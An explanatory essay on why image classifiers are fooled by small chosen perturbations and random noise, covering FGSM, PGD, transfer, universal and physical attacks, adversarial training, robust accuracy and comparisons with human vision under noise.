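# Image classifiers fooled by small perturbations and noise, and what the failures show about shortcut features

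## How an image classifier reaches a label, and what counts as a failure

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and scores each label in a fixed list. If the list contains "stapler" and "laptop", a well-trained classifier given a clear photograph of a stapler will score "stapler" highest. Researchers have known for more than ten years how to make changes to such a photograph that a person doesn't notice but that cause the same classifier to score "laptop" highest, often with great confidence. A common explanation is that the classifier learned to rely on cues that accompany staplers in its training photographs, while people rely on other cues. This may be right, but a wrong label alone doesn't establish it. How much a wrong label does establish depends on how the classifier reaches a label and exactly how someone changed the photograph.

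The stapler example is hypothetical. No published experiment appears to report this pair of labels, and it could not occur with the most widely used label list, ImageNet's. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, the list's 1,000 entries include "laptop" and "notebook computer" but not "stapler". Office-31, a collection of 4,110 images of things found around an office, has labels for both staplers and laptops, according to the class list in the software library dalib. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes attacks on three classifiers trained on Office-31, so the example is at least realistic.

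*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows a photograph that SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on more than a million ImageNet images, correctly labels "golden retriever". After a small, specific change to the pixels, the network labels it "cabbage butterfly", though the picture looks the same to the eye. The experimenters chose the butterfly label arbitrarily, replacing the demonstration code's original target, "great white shark".

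### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. During training, a program runs labelled photographs through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the correct label's score rises relative to the others. This procedure does not specify which properties of a photograph should determine the score.

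A feature is any function of the image whose value the classifier can use as evidence for a label. Examples include the hinged metal arm of a stapler, the average brightness of the image's left edge, a wooden desk in the background, and a texture too faint for anyone to see. The definition is broad because limiting features to, say, parts of objects would mean assuming from the start that classifiers and people use the same kind of evidence.

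The last layer puts out one number per label, the logit. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (2022) describes logits as scores for how likely each label is to be the right one, on no fixed scale: they can be negative, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function named softmax turns them into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Writing z for a logit and K for the number of labels, it gives label i the value

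exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

That value is the classifier's confidence in the label. With only "stapler" and "laptop" on the list, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the lead of the label's logit over the other. A lead of 0 gives 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives about 99.3%. To turn a 99.3% "stapler" into a 99.3% "laptop", a change to the image has to move the lead of "stapler" by 10, from +5 to −5. Confidence also depends on the length of the list. A label that leads each of 999 others by 5 has a confidence of only about 13%.

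The confidence depends on the scale that training happened to give the logits, as well as on any evidence in the image, so 99.3% doesn't imply that the classifier is right 993 times in 1,000. If an engineer divides every logit by 2 before applying softmax, the lead of 5 becomes 2.5 and the confidence falls to 92.4%. Multiplying every logit by 2 instead raises it above 99.99%. Neither change alters the order of the labels for any image, so the classifier is right exactly as often as before.

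We can measure how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, it correctly labels a share p of the images to which it assigns that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the newer networks of the time made fewer mistakes than older ones but were worse calibrated. The simplest remedy it found, and often the most effective, was the division just described, using the single divisor (the "temperature") that best matches confidence to accuracy on a set of held-out photographs.

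Calibration does not rule out errors like the stapler, though. It is a property of averages over a population of images, and an image picked or built because the classifier gets it wrong is not a random draw from that population. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrated all of its classifiers before searching for confident mistakes, so that poor calibration could not explain any it found.

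Softmax divides 100% of the confidence among the labels on the list, with none reserved for "none of these". An ImageNet classifier shown a stapler, which is not on its list, must label it as something else, and may do so with high confidence. A classifier can also be confident when the object isn't visible. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes one that reached over 90% confidence mainly from the borders of images. On ordinary photographs, a more confident answer is usually more likely to be correct, but this has not been shown to hold for unusual or altered photographs.

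### Familiar and unfamiliar photographs

Most experiments on these failures use one of two image collections, ImageNet or CIFAR-10. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, drawn from Flickr and other search engines. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 10 labels, such as "dog" and "truck", and images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take less computation, so many results were obtained on it first, and some only on it.

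In both collections the test images come from the same source as the training images. Statisticians call such data i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which here means that the two sets of photographs differ only by chance. If staplers mostly lie on desks in the training set, they mostly lie on desks in the test set, and a classifier that relies partly on the desk loses no accuracy. Images gathered differently are out-of-distribution, or o.o.d. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay on neural networks by three researchers, argues that i.i.d. tests require only a weak form of generalisation and cannot distinguish an intended solution from a shortcut, a rule that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change.

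Labels need some care before errors are counted, because some images show several objects. ImageNet's builders used a search engine to find candidate images for each label, then asked people whether the label fitted each image, not which label fitted best. If a photograph of a desk with a stapler and an open laptop is labelled "stapler", the answer "laptop" counts as an error even though there is a laptop in the picture.

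The correct label for an altered image is usually taken to be the one people gave the original, assuming that so small a change leaves the object the same. *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* measures success by a "fooling ratio", the share of images whose label changes, but a changed label is not always an error. One of its Office-31 classifiers labelled only 78.72% of unaltered images correctly, and altering one of the images it got wrong might have corrected the label. For the stapler, a changed label counts as a failure only if the classifier labelled the original correctly and people would still give the altered image the same label.

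### How large a change is

A perturbation is a change added to an image's pixel values, and the budget, written ε, is the largest change that an experiment allows. The most common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Papers usually rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1, so budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to 4 of its 255 steps, or about 1.6% of the range. A budget of 8/255 allows 8 steps, or about 3.1%, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. All of the values can change by that much at once, each either up or down.

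The other usual measure is Euclidean length (the L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on this length restricts the total change but not how it is distributed across the values. A length of 1 is enough to take one value from black to full brightness, or to move all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by about two-thirds of a step. A Euclidean limit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size. Moving every value by 8/255 produces a length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a 224-by-224 image.

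Neither measure matches what people notice. Brightening a whole photograph by 20 steps exceeds a budget of 8/255, but hardly anyone would think the stapler had changed. Sliding the photograph sideways by one pixel can change the values along every sharp edge by a hundred steps or more, and nobody would notice. Budgets are popular because they are easy to state and enforce, and because almost any change within a small budget leaves the object recognisable, but they also exclude many harmless changes.

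### Three ways to get "laptop" from a stapler

The following failures differ in who or what selected the image, and that affects what we can learn about the classifier from each. Popular accounts, and some technical ones, treat these failures as one phenomenon.

Someone may have searched for the change deliberately, using an algorithm that estimates how the classifier's scores respond to each pixel value. The algorithm then shifts the values in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, within the budget, to produce an adversarial example. In the best-known case, a classifier labels a panda "gibbon", which Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes as the effect of "a specific pattern of noise". The pattern looks like television static, but the everyday word "noise" can mislead, because the pattern isn't random and depends on the weights of the network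 under attack. The change to each value is smaller than one of the 255 steps, too fine for an ordinary image file to store.

Random noise is a change drawn without reference to any model, such as an independent Gaussian value added to each pixel. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) compares the effects of such noise and searched-for perturbations on a classifier of handwritten digits. On digits with a searched-for perturbation, the classifier's accuracy was 0%, as expected, since the search kept only changes that worked. The typical change was 0.063 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale (a root-mean-square average, which is Euclidean length adjusted for the number of pixels). On digits with Gaussian noise of 0.1, which is over 50% larger, accuracy was 51%. The larger change without the structure did less damage, but the classifier still got about half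 of the digits wrong.

*Can you hear me now?* (2020), a comparison of human and machine perception, also distinguishes "perturbed" inputs, such as an orange that the machine labels "missile" after a slight alteration, from "fooling" inputs, such as meaningless static that it labels "dog". No label on the list is correct for a fooling image, so the error reflects the lack of a "none of these" option more than how the classifier tells staplers from laptops.

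Classifiers also fail on photographs that nobody has altered. A stapler standing on end in a bathroom sink is still obviously a stapler, but few training images look like that. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home, with a phone app choosing the room, camera angle and object rotation at random. The 50,000 images that passed checking cover 313 kinds of object. On the 113 kinds also in ImageNet, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40–45 percentage points lower than they had on ImageNet. ResNet-152, one of the six, ranked the right label first for only 29% of the images. Its accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms for an object, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers kept only the favourable conditions. Seven people reached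 about 95% on the slightly different task of saying which objects were present, a figure that Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

Those networks are old, and some newer models score much higher. HyperAI's *Image classification on ObjectNet* lists 72.2% for ALIGN, a model trained on a very large set of captioned web images, and 35.77% for NASNet-A, one of the original six. The figures come from separate papers with different training data, so they show that the gap has narrowed but not why. Widely used tools still make mistakes on odd combinations. Weiss et al. reported in November 2025 that they gave a captioning website two photographs, each showing one camel and one horse. It described one as "two camels" and the other as "two horses".

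Unaltered photographs can also be hand-picked because they fool classifiers. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI* (2019) describes such a collection, compiled by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. It includes a squirrel labelled "sea lion" and a dragonfly labelled "manhole cover". Hendrycks calls the pictures "natural adversarial examples", although no one searched for a change to the pixels. Because the collection is made up of known failures, it cannot show how often classifiers fail, which ObjectNet's random instructions were designed to measure.

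*Spartan Networks* (2018) gives a simple version of the inference people draw from such failures. Classifiers almost always label ordinary images correctly but are likely to mislabel images that an adversary has altered, which people still label correctly if given enough time. The paper concludes that classifiers focus on features that are not essential to the true class and that differ from the features people learn. That conclusion is about a classifier's internal processing, but the evidence covers only its inputs and outputs. An alteration found by search may have reversed a faint pattern that distinguishes laptops from staplers in the training data, or it may have exploited an accident in one network's weights. Noise may have hidden the outline that a person would have used. The stapler in the sink comes closer to testing a specific cue, but the lighting and angle have probably changed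 along with the room. It is therefore unclear which of these failures, if any, show that a classifier uses the wrong features, meaning features other than those that make the object a stapler.

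## Perturbations chosen to fool the model

This subject became well known through small changes found by searching for ones that fool the model. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported such changes for image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that a barely visible change to a correctly labelled photograph could make even a network that was very good at recognising images label it differently. In their best-known demonstration, they changed photographs of quite different things, and AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before, labelled every one of them "ostrich".

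The ostriches were no accident, because the experimenters had picked the wrong label in advance and then looked for the nearest image that would receive it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, writes the search as finding the altered image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

c · ‖x − x′‖² + L(x′, t).

Here x is the original image and t is the chosen label. L is the loss, a number that falls as the classifier's confidence in t rises. The first term grows with distance from the original, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the loss. The search runs with different values of c and keeps the closest image that the classifier labels t. Each image needs its own search, which takes many passes through the network.

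A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a formula that needs only one calculation per image. They tested it on GoogLeNet, a newer ImageNet network, with a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel value by at most 0.007. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, that is about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. In the paper's figure, the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3%. It labelled the pattern of changes alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence, so it did not recognise a gibbon in the pattern itself.

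Goodfellow and colleagues changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, as KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* notes, so an attacker couldn't have sent the altered panda as an ordinary image file. Attacks that can change pixel values by a few whole steps don't have this limitation.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived their formula from the simplest classifier there is, one that computes a weighted sum. Suppose the lead of "stapler" over "laptop" is

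lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

where the x's are the n pixel values, the w's are weights and b is a constant. An attacker may add a change ηᵢ to each value, as long as no change is larger than ε in either direction. The lead then moves by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Each term depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time: lower the value by the full ε where its weight is positive, and raise it by the full ε where its weight is negative. Every term now reduces the lead by ε times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is m, the total reduction is

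ε × m × n,

and no other change within the budget does more damage. The budget caps ε, but nothing caps n, which grows with the resolution of the image.

In an invented example, a photograph of a stapler has 150,528 pixel values on the 0-to-1 scale, and every weight is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. "Stapler" leads "laptop" by 5 logits, which is 99.3% confidence if there are no other labels. If each value can change by at most 2/255, the worst-case perturbation moves every value by 0.00784. Each change reduces the lead by less than 0.0001, but together they reduce it by 0.00784 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. The lead drops from +5 to −6.8, and the classifier labels the photograph "laptop" with about 99.9% confidence. Random increases and decreases of the same size would mostly cancel out. A worst-case change of only 0.85/255 per value would have been enough to bring the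 two labels level.

A neural network isn't a weighted sum, but over a small enough range it behaves roughly like one. Training relies on a procedure called backpropagation, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same procedure can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. That list of responses is the gradient, written ∇ₓJ, where J is the loss for the correct label. It plays the part of the weights in the sum above, and the same reasoning gives

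x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It uses only the direction of each pixel value's effect on the loss and ignores the size of that effect. The limit applies to each value separately, so there is no reason to change any value by less than the full amount allowed.

The method is exact for a classifier that really is a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images perturbed with a budget of 0.25. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits, which are almost pure black and white. The worst-case pattern for this model consists of the signs of its weights, and even in this simple case people see no obvious connection between the pattern and 3s or 7s. So a meaningless-looking pattern is not by itself a sign of anything strange inside a deep network.

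The method also worked on networks. With the same budget, a maxout network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.1 (about a fifth of the typical spread of the pixel values after preprocessing) produced an error rate of 87.15% at 96.6% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. By comparison, a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear, got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%.

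The linear picture leaves out a lot. A black pixel can't get darker, real weights differ in size, and an ImageNet classifier has 998 other labels that may overtake both "stapler" and "laptop". More importantly, the gradient describes the network only near the original image. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the one-step method to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. A budget of 2/255 halved its accuracy, but raising the budget as far as 32/255 made little further difference. If the score were linear, the larger budget would have shifted the lead by sixteen times as much, and the network should have misclassified nearly every image. The single step evidently goes in a good direction at first and then overshoots.

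### Many small steps

An attack can avoid overshooting by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step, on a scale from 0 to 255. After each step, they clipped any value that had moved outside the budget or the scale. For instance, with a budget of 8/255, a red value that started at 120 and reaches 129 goes back to 128. Their rule for the number of steps gives 10 for this budget.

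Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated method the standard one, under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. One repetition is

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓJ) ),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, is the clipping just described. They started each search from a random point within the budget, so that several searches on one image could explore different regions.

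Repeating the step makes the attack much stronger. Kurakin and colleagues tested samples of 102 randomly chosen images, and Inception v3 classified about three-quarters of them correctly before the attack. With a budget of 4/255, a single step cut its accuracy to 33.3%, and the repeated version cut it to 12.7%. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around a single image. It reached many different perturbations, often at nearly right angles to each other, but they raised the loss by very similar amounts. This also departs from the linear picture, in which an image has exactly one worst perturbation.

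So far the search has only pushed the loss for the correct label up and has left the choice of wrong label to the network. This is an untargeted search, and the panda became a gibbon in this way. Kurakin and colleagues found untargeted errors rather dull on ImageNet, where the network may just mistake one breed of sled dog for another. A targeted search names the wrong label t in advance and pushes the loss for t down:

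x ← Π( x − α · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)) ).

The target was the label to which the network had assigned the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. On a sample where the network classified 78.4% of the unaltered images correctly, it classified none correctly after this search with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

If an untargeted search makes a classifier label a photograph of a stapler "laptop", the label gives some indication of which wrong answer was easiest to reach from that photograph. After a targeted search, the label mostly reflects the experimenter's choice and doesn't show that the classifier treats staplers and laptops as similar.

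### Perturbations that work on other models and other images

An attacker needs a network's weights to compute its gradients, but not always to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training images, a property called transfer. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, search for perturbations that fool it, and send the altered images to a system whose weights are secret.

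How well perturbations transfer depends heavily on the models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks on the same digits from different random starting weights and combined their answers. Perturbations designed against all twelve caused 91.1% errors, and those designed against just one still caused 87.9%. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. When a maxout network and a much simpler weighted-sum classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if errors were spread evenly. Some of the competing explanations for this agreement bear directly on whether perturbations contain real evidence about the label.

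Perturbations can carry over between images as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one fixed pattern that would change the label of almost any photograph. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to stay within a size limit. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the finished patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of ImageNet's validation images across six networks. These percentages, called fooling ratios, count every changed label, including any that changed from wrong to right.

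The same patterns also changed between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels on the other networks in the study. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet gave most kinds of altered image one of a few dominant labels, which the algorithm had not been told to target. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Whatever the reason, a pattern that gives many unrelated objects the same label can't work by altering details specific to one kind of object.

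### In front of a camera

All of these attacks feed pixel values directly into the network. Photographing an image adds blur and noise and changes the lighting and angle slightly, any of which might wipe out a change of a few intensity levels per pixel. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld mobile phone under ordinary indoor light. They then cropped out the images and gave them to Inception v3.

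The one-step method, with a budget of 16/255, reduced the network's accuracy on photographed images to 36.4%, compared with 79.8% for clean images photographed in the same way. Printing and photographing the images undid almost none of the damage. The targeted, repeated search reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files, but accuracy recovered to 60.0% on the photographs, not far below the 71.1% for clean prints. The stronger attack depends on finer adjustments, which printing and photographing destroy, so a perturbation's success on a digital file is a poor guide to its success in the physical world.

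In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues dealt with the problem by simulating printing and photography during the search. At each step, their algorithm draws a random set of conditions, such as rotation, distance, lighting and printing errors, and computes what the classifier would receive under them. It then adjusts the colours to raise the average confidence in the target label over all these conditions. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, each with a randomly chosen target label, and photographed each object 100 times from a variety of viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. The network had labelled the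 same objects correctly every time in their normal colours.

Athalye and colleagues report that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive more viewing conditions. In their computer simulations, the average colour change for 3D objects was about a hundred times that for flat images. The turtle still looks like a turtle, but the change to its colouring is visible.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a small printed sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene, without knowing what else the scene will contain. With the sticker on a table, a network called VGG16 labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. That figure is the network's confidence for one photograph, not the attack's success rate. *PatchCleanser* (2021), which proposes a defence, distinguishes this physical attack from LaVAN, a similar attack that pastes a visible patch into the digital file.

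The patch supports a different claim from the panda. It can change a few pixels by any amount but leaves the rest alone, so it exceeds any budget discussed here, and anyone looking at the table can see it. People disregard it because they consider it irrelevant to identifying what is on the table. The classifier lets this one conspicuous region outweigh the rest of the picture, which is arguably a mistake about importance. With the panda, the classifier responds to differences that people don't perceive at all. A theory could explain one of these mistakes but not the other.

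### Training against the attack

One defence is to train the network on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the one-step method, computing new perturbations against the current version of the network throughout training. The maxout network's error rate on one-step perturbations fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence when it made a mistake was still 81.4%.

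Mądry and colleagues gave this kind of training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label of image x and δ is any perturbation within the budget. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the defender's. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered versions. With seven steps of PGD per image, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, this takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

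Robustness depended on the strength of the attack used in training and on the size of the network. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step perturbations with a large budget learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image the same label. The group's large CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8/255, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

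Perturbations made for other models hurt the robust network much less than those made for it directly. Its accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations made for a separately trained copy of it and 86.0% against those made for an ordinarily trained copy, only slightly below its accuracy on clean images. A defence tested only against perturbations made for other models would therefore look far better than it is.

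### What a robust accuracy is worth

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a stated budget. Ideally, it would be the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error, but there are too many possible perturbations to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 lets each of them take up to 17 different whole-number settings. Even when every attack tried on an image fails, a perturbation that the attacks missed may still fool the classifier. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the ideal one, and a better attack can only lower it.

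The bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation had supposedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it 100% of the time. Mądry and colleagues mention another paper that reported 70% accuracy under the one-step attack with a budget of 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, on which no classifier can do better than guess, so the 70% reflected the weakness of the attack.

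To make such results harder to produce by accident, researchers now usually report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standardised set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four ImageNet classifiers selected for their high robust accuracy. All four were adversarially trained and attacked with a perturbation budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were on RobustBench when Reznik and colleagues consulted it in February 2025.

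| Classifier | Unaltered images | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The figures come from a random sample of 1,000 validation images, so each could be off by about 3 points. They are still a large improvement on the undefended Inception v3, which got 12.7% at the same budget against an attack of only about five steps. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points more than 100 steps of PGD did, and a later attack may lower it further. Even at face value, the figures show that AutoAttack turned at least a fifth of Swin-L's correct answers into errors, and two-fifths of ResNet-101's, without changing any pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

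The figures also apply only to the perturbation budget tested. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit classifier with perturbations slightly larger than those in its training, its accuracy dropped sharply. Adversarial training makes a classifier's labels more stable within a range that the engineers have chosen, but accuracy under attack doesn't measure whether the classifier then relies on the same features as people do.

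## Random noise and how it relates to chosen perturbations

Suppose someone alters the stapler photograph by tossing a coin for each of its 150,528 pixel values, raising the value by 2/255 for heads and lowering it by 2/255 for tails. The invented weighted-sum classifier gives every value a weight of size 0.01, so each toss moves the lead of "stapler" over "laptop" by 0.0000784 in one direction or the other. The worst-case pattern lines up all of these moves and cuts the lead by 11.8, but coin tosses mostly cancel out. Their sum averages zero, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far it strays from that average, grows only with the square root of the number of tosses:

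0.00784 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03.

The worst-case shift is larger by a factor of about 388, the square root of 150,528. A lead of 5 puts the classifier about 164 standard deviations from a tie, so in practice this noise would never change the label.

Much larger random noise can change the label. A normal distribution has 1% of its values more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the classifier outputs "laptop" 1% of the time once the standard deviation of the lead reaches 5/2.33, or about 2.1. Reaching that level requires changing every pixel value by about 141 of the 255 steps (ignoring the limits at black and white), while the worst-case pattern needs less than one step to produce a tie. Noise of 141 steps is impossible to overlook, which is why random noise that flips a label is usually visible and a chosen perturbation often isn't. The ratio is smaller for smaller images,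 at about 55 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values.

### Random directions in real networks

This calculation assumes a weighted sum. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out when it also holds for other classifiers. Their analysis uses the decision boundary, the set of images at which two labels tie. The shortest Euclidean distance from a photograph to this boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance to it in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, up to a constant factor, where d is the number of pixel values. The boundary has to be flat because the random path is about 400 times as long as the shortest one on ImageNet, and over that distance a curved boundary can bend far towards the photograph or away from it.

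Fawzi and colleagues also analysed an attacker who draws m patterns at random and then searches for the best combination of them. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest possible one, where d is the number of input dimensions. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation is only about ten times as long as in the worst case, and may still be too faint to see. They tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network. For values of m from d down to d/100, the average length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one.

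Those measurements don't cover purely random noise, but the paper illustrates it with a photograph of a cauliflower. The network VGG-F labels the photograph "artichoke" when random noise, a combination of ten random patterns or a worst-case perturbation is added, but only the random noise is obvious. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives similar √d rules for those two kinds of noise and reports that they accurately predicted the robustness of deep networks.

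In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The network labelled the altered photograph "pineapple", though the photograph looked unchanged. An attacker can evidently succeed even with a restricted choice of patterns.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

The same geometry also works in reverse. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from how often a classifier makes mistakes under Gaussian noise and asked how close the nearest mistake must be. In a weighted sum, only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary matters. That part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the same as the noise in a single pixel value. The classifier makes a mistake when it exceeds the distance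 D to the boundary, so an error rate μ implies a distance of

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share μ of the values below it. For an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, it is −2.33. If σ is 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original, which is about 24 times as far as the nearest error.

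The formula also shows why good performance in noise offers little protection against chosen perturbations. Reducing the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million only raises the distance from 0.23 to about 0.48. This fits with an earlier proof, cited in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

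Ford and colleagues then tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copproduced errors, and they used PGD to search for the error nearest to the original image. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from it, and its errors were farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" when σ was 0.08. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found one at 0.189. But an untargeted search found a different error, "indri" (a kind of lemur), at only 0.024, which sampling noise had not revealed.

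Part of the link can be proved. If a share μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. This guarantee doesn't cover the clean photograph, which could in principle lie far from any error. Mądry and colleagues' robust digit classifier is such an exception. Ford and colleagues found that its training had improved its resistance to small perturbations but not its accuracy in noise. For clean photographs, then, the link is a pattern that holds for many networks but not all.

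I think the result explains much of why adversarial examples are so close to ordinary photographs. A classifier that misclassifies 1% of visibly noisy pictures can have errors nearby without a strangely shaped decision boundary. But the formula involves only an error rate and a distance, and it would also hold for a classifier that used a weighted sum of exactly the cues people use. It therefore doesn't show whether a classifier relies on the wrong features, or why it misclassifies noisy pictures that people can still recognize.

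### People and networks in the same noise

Researchers can test both people and networks on noisy pictures, but they can't run a gradient attack on a person. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) had people and three ImageNet networks sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog", "chair" and "bottle". Five people, including one of the study's authors, took part in the noise experiment. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a burst of static. The static was meant to limit further processing in the brain, because the networks process a picture in a single pass.

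The experimenters converted the pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30%. They then added a random amount between −w and +w to each pixel, where w is the noise width on the 0-to-1 scale. A width of 0.1 changes each pixel by up to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. This does more damage than it would to a full-contrast picture, because the low-contrast picture spans less than a third of the range.

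| | No added noise | Noise width 0.1 | Width at which about 46% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.50% | 75.13% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.91% | 44.02% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.70% | 34.02% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.00% | 19.29% | 0.06 |

Without noise, two of the networks were more accurate than the people, who had little time to look at the images. With noise of width 0.1, the people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and the networks' fell by 46 to 51.

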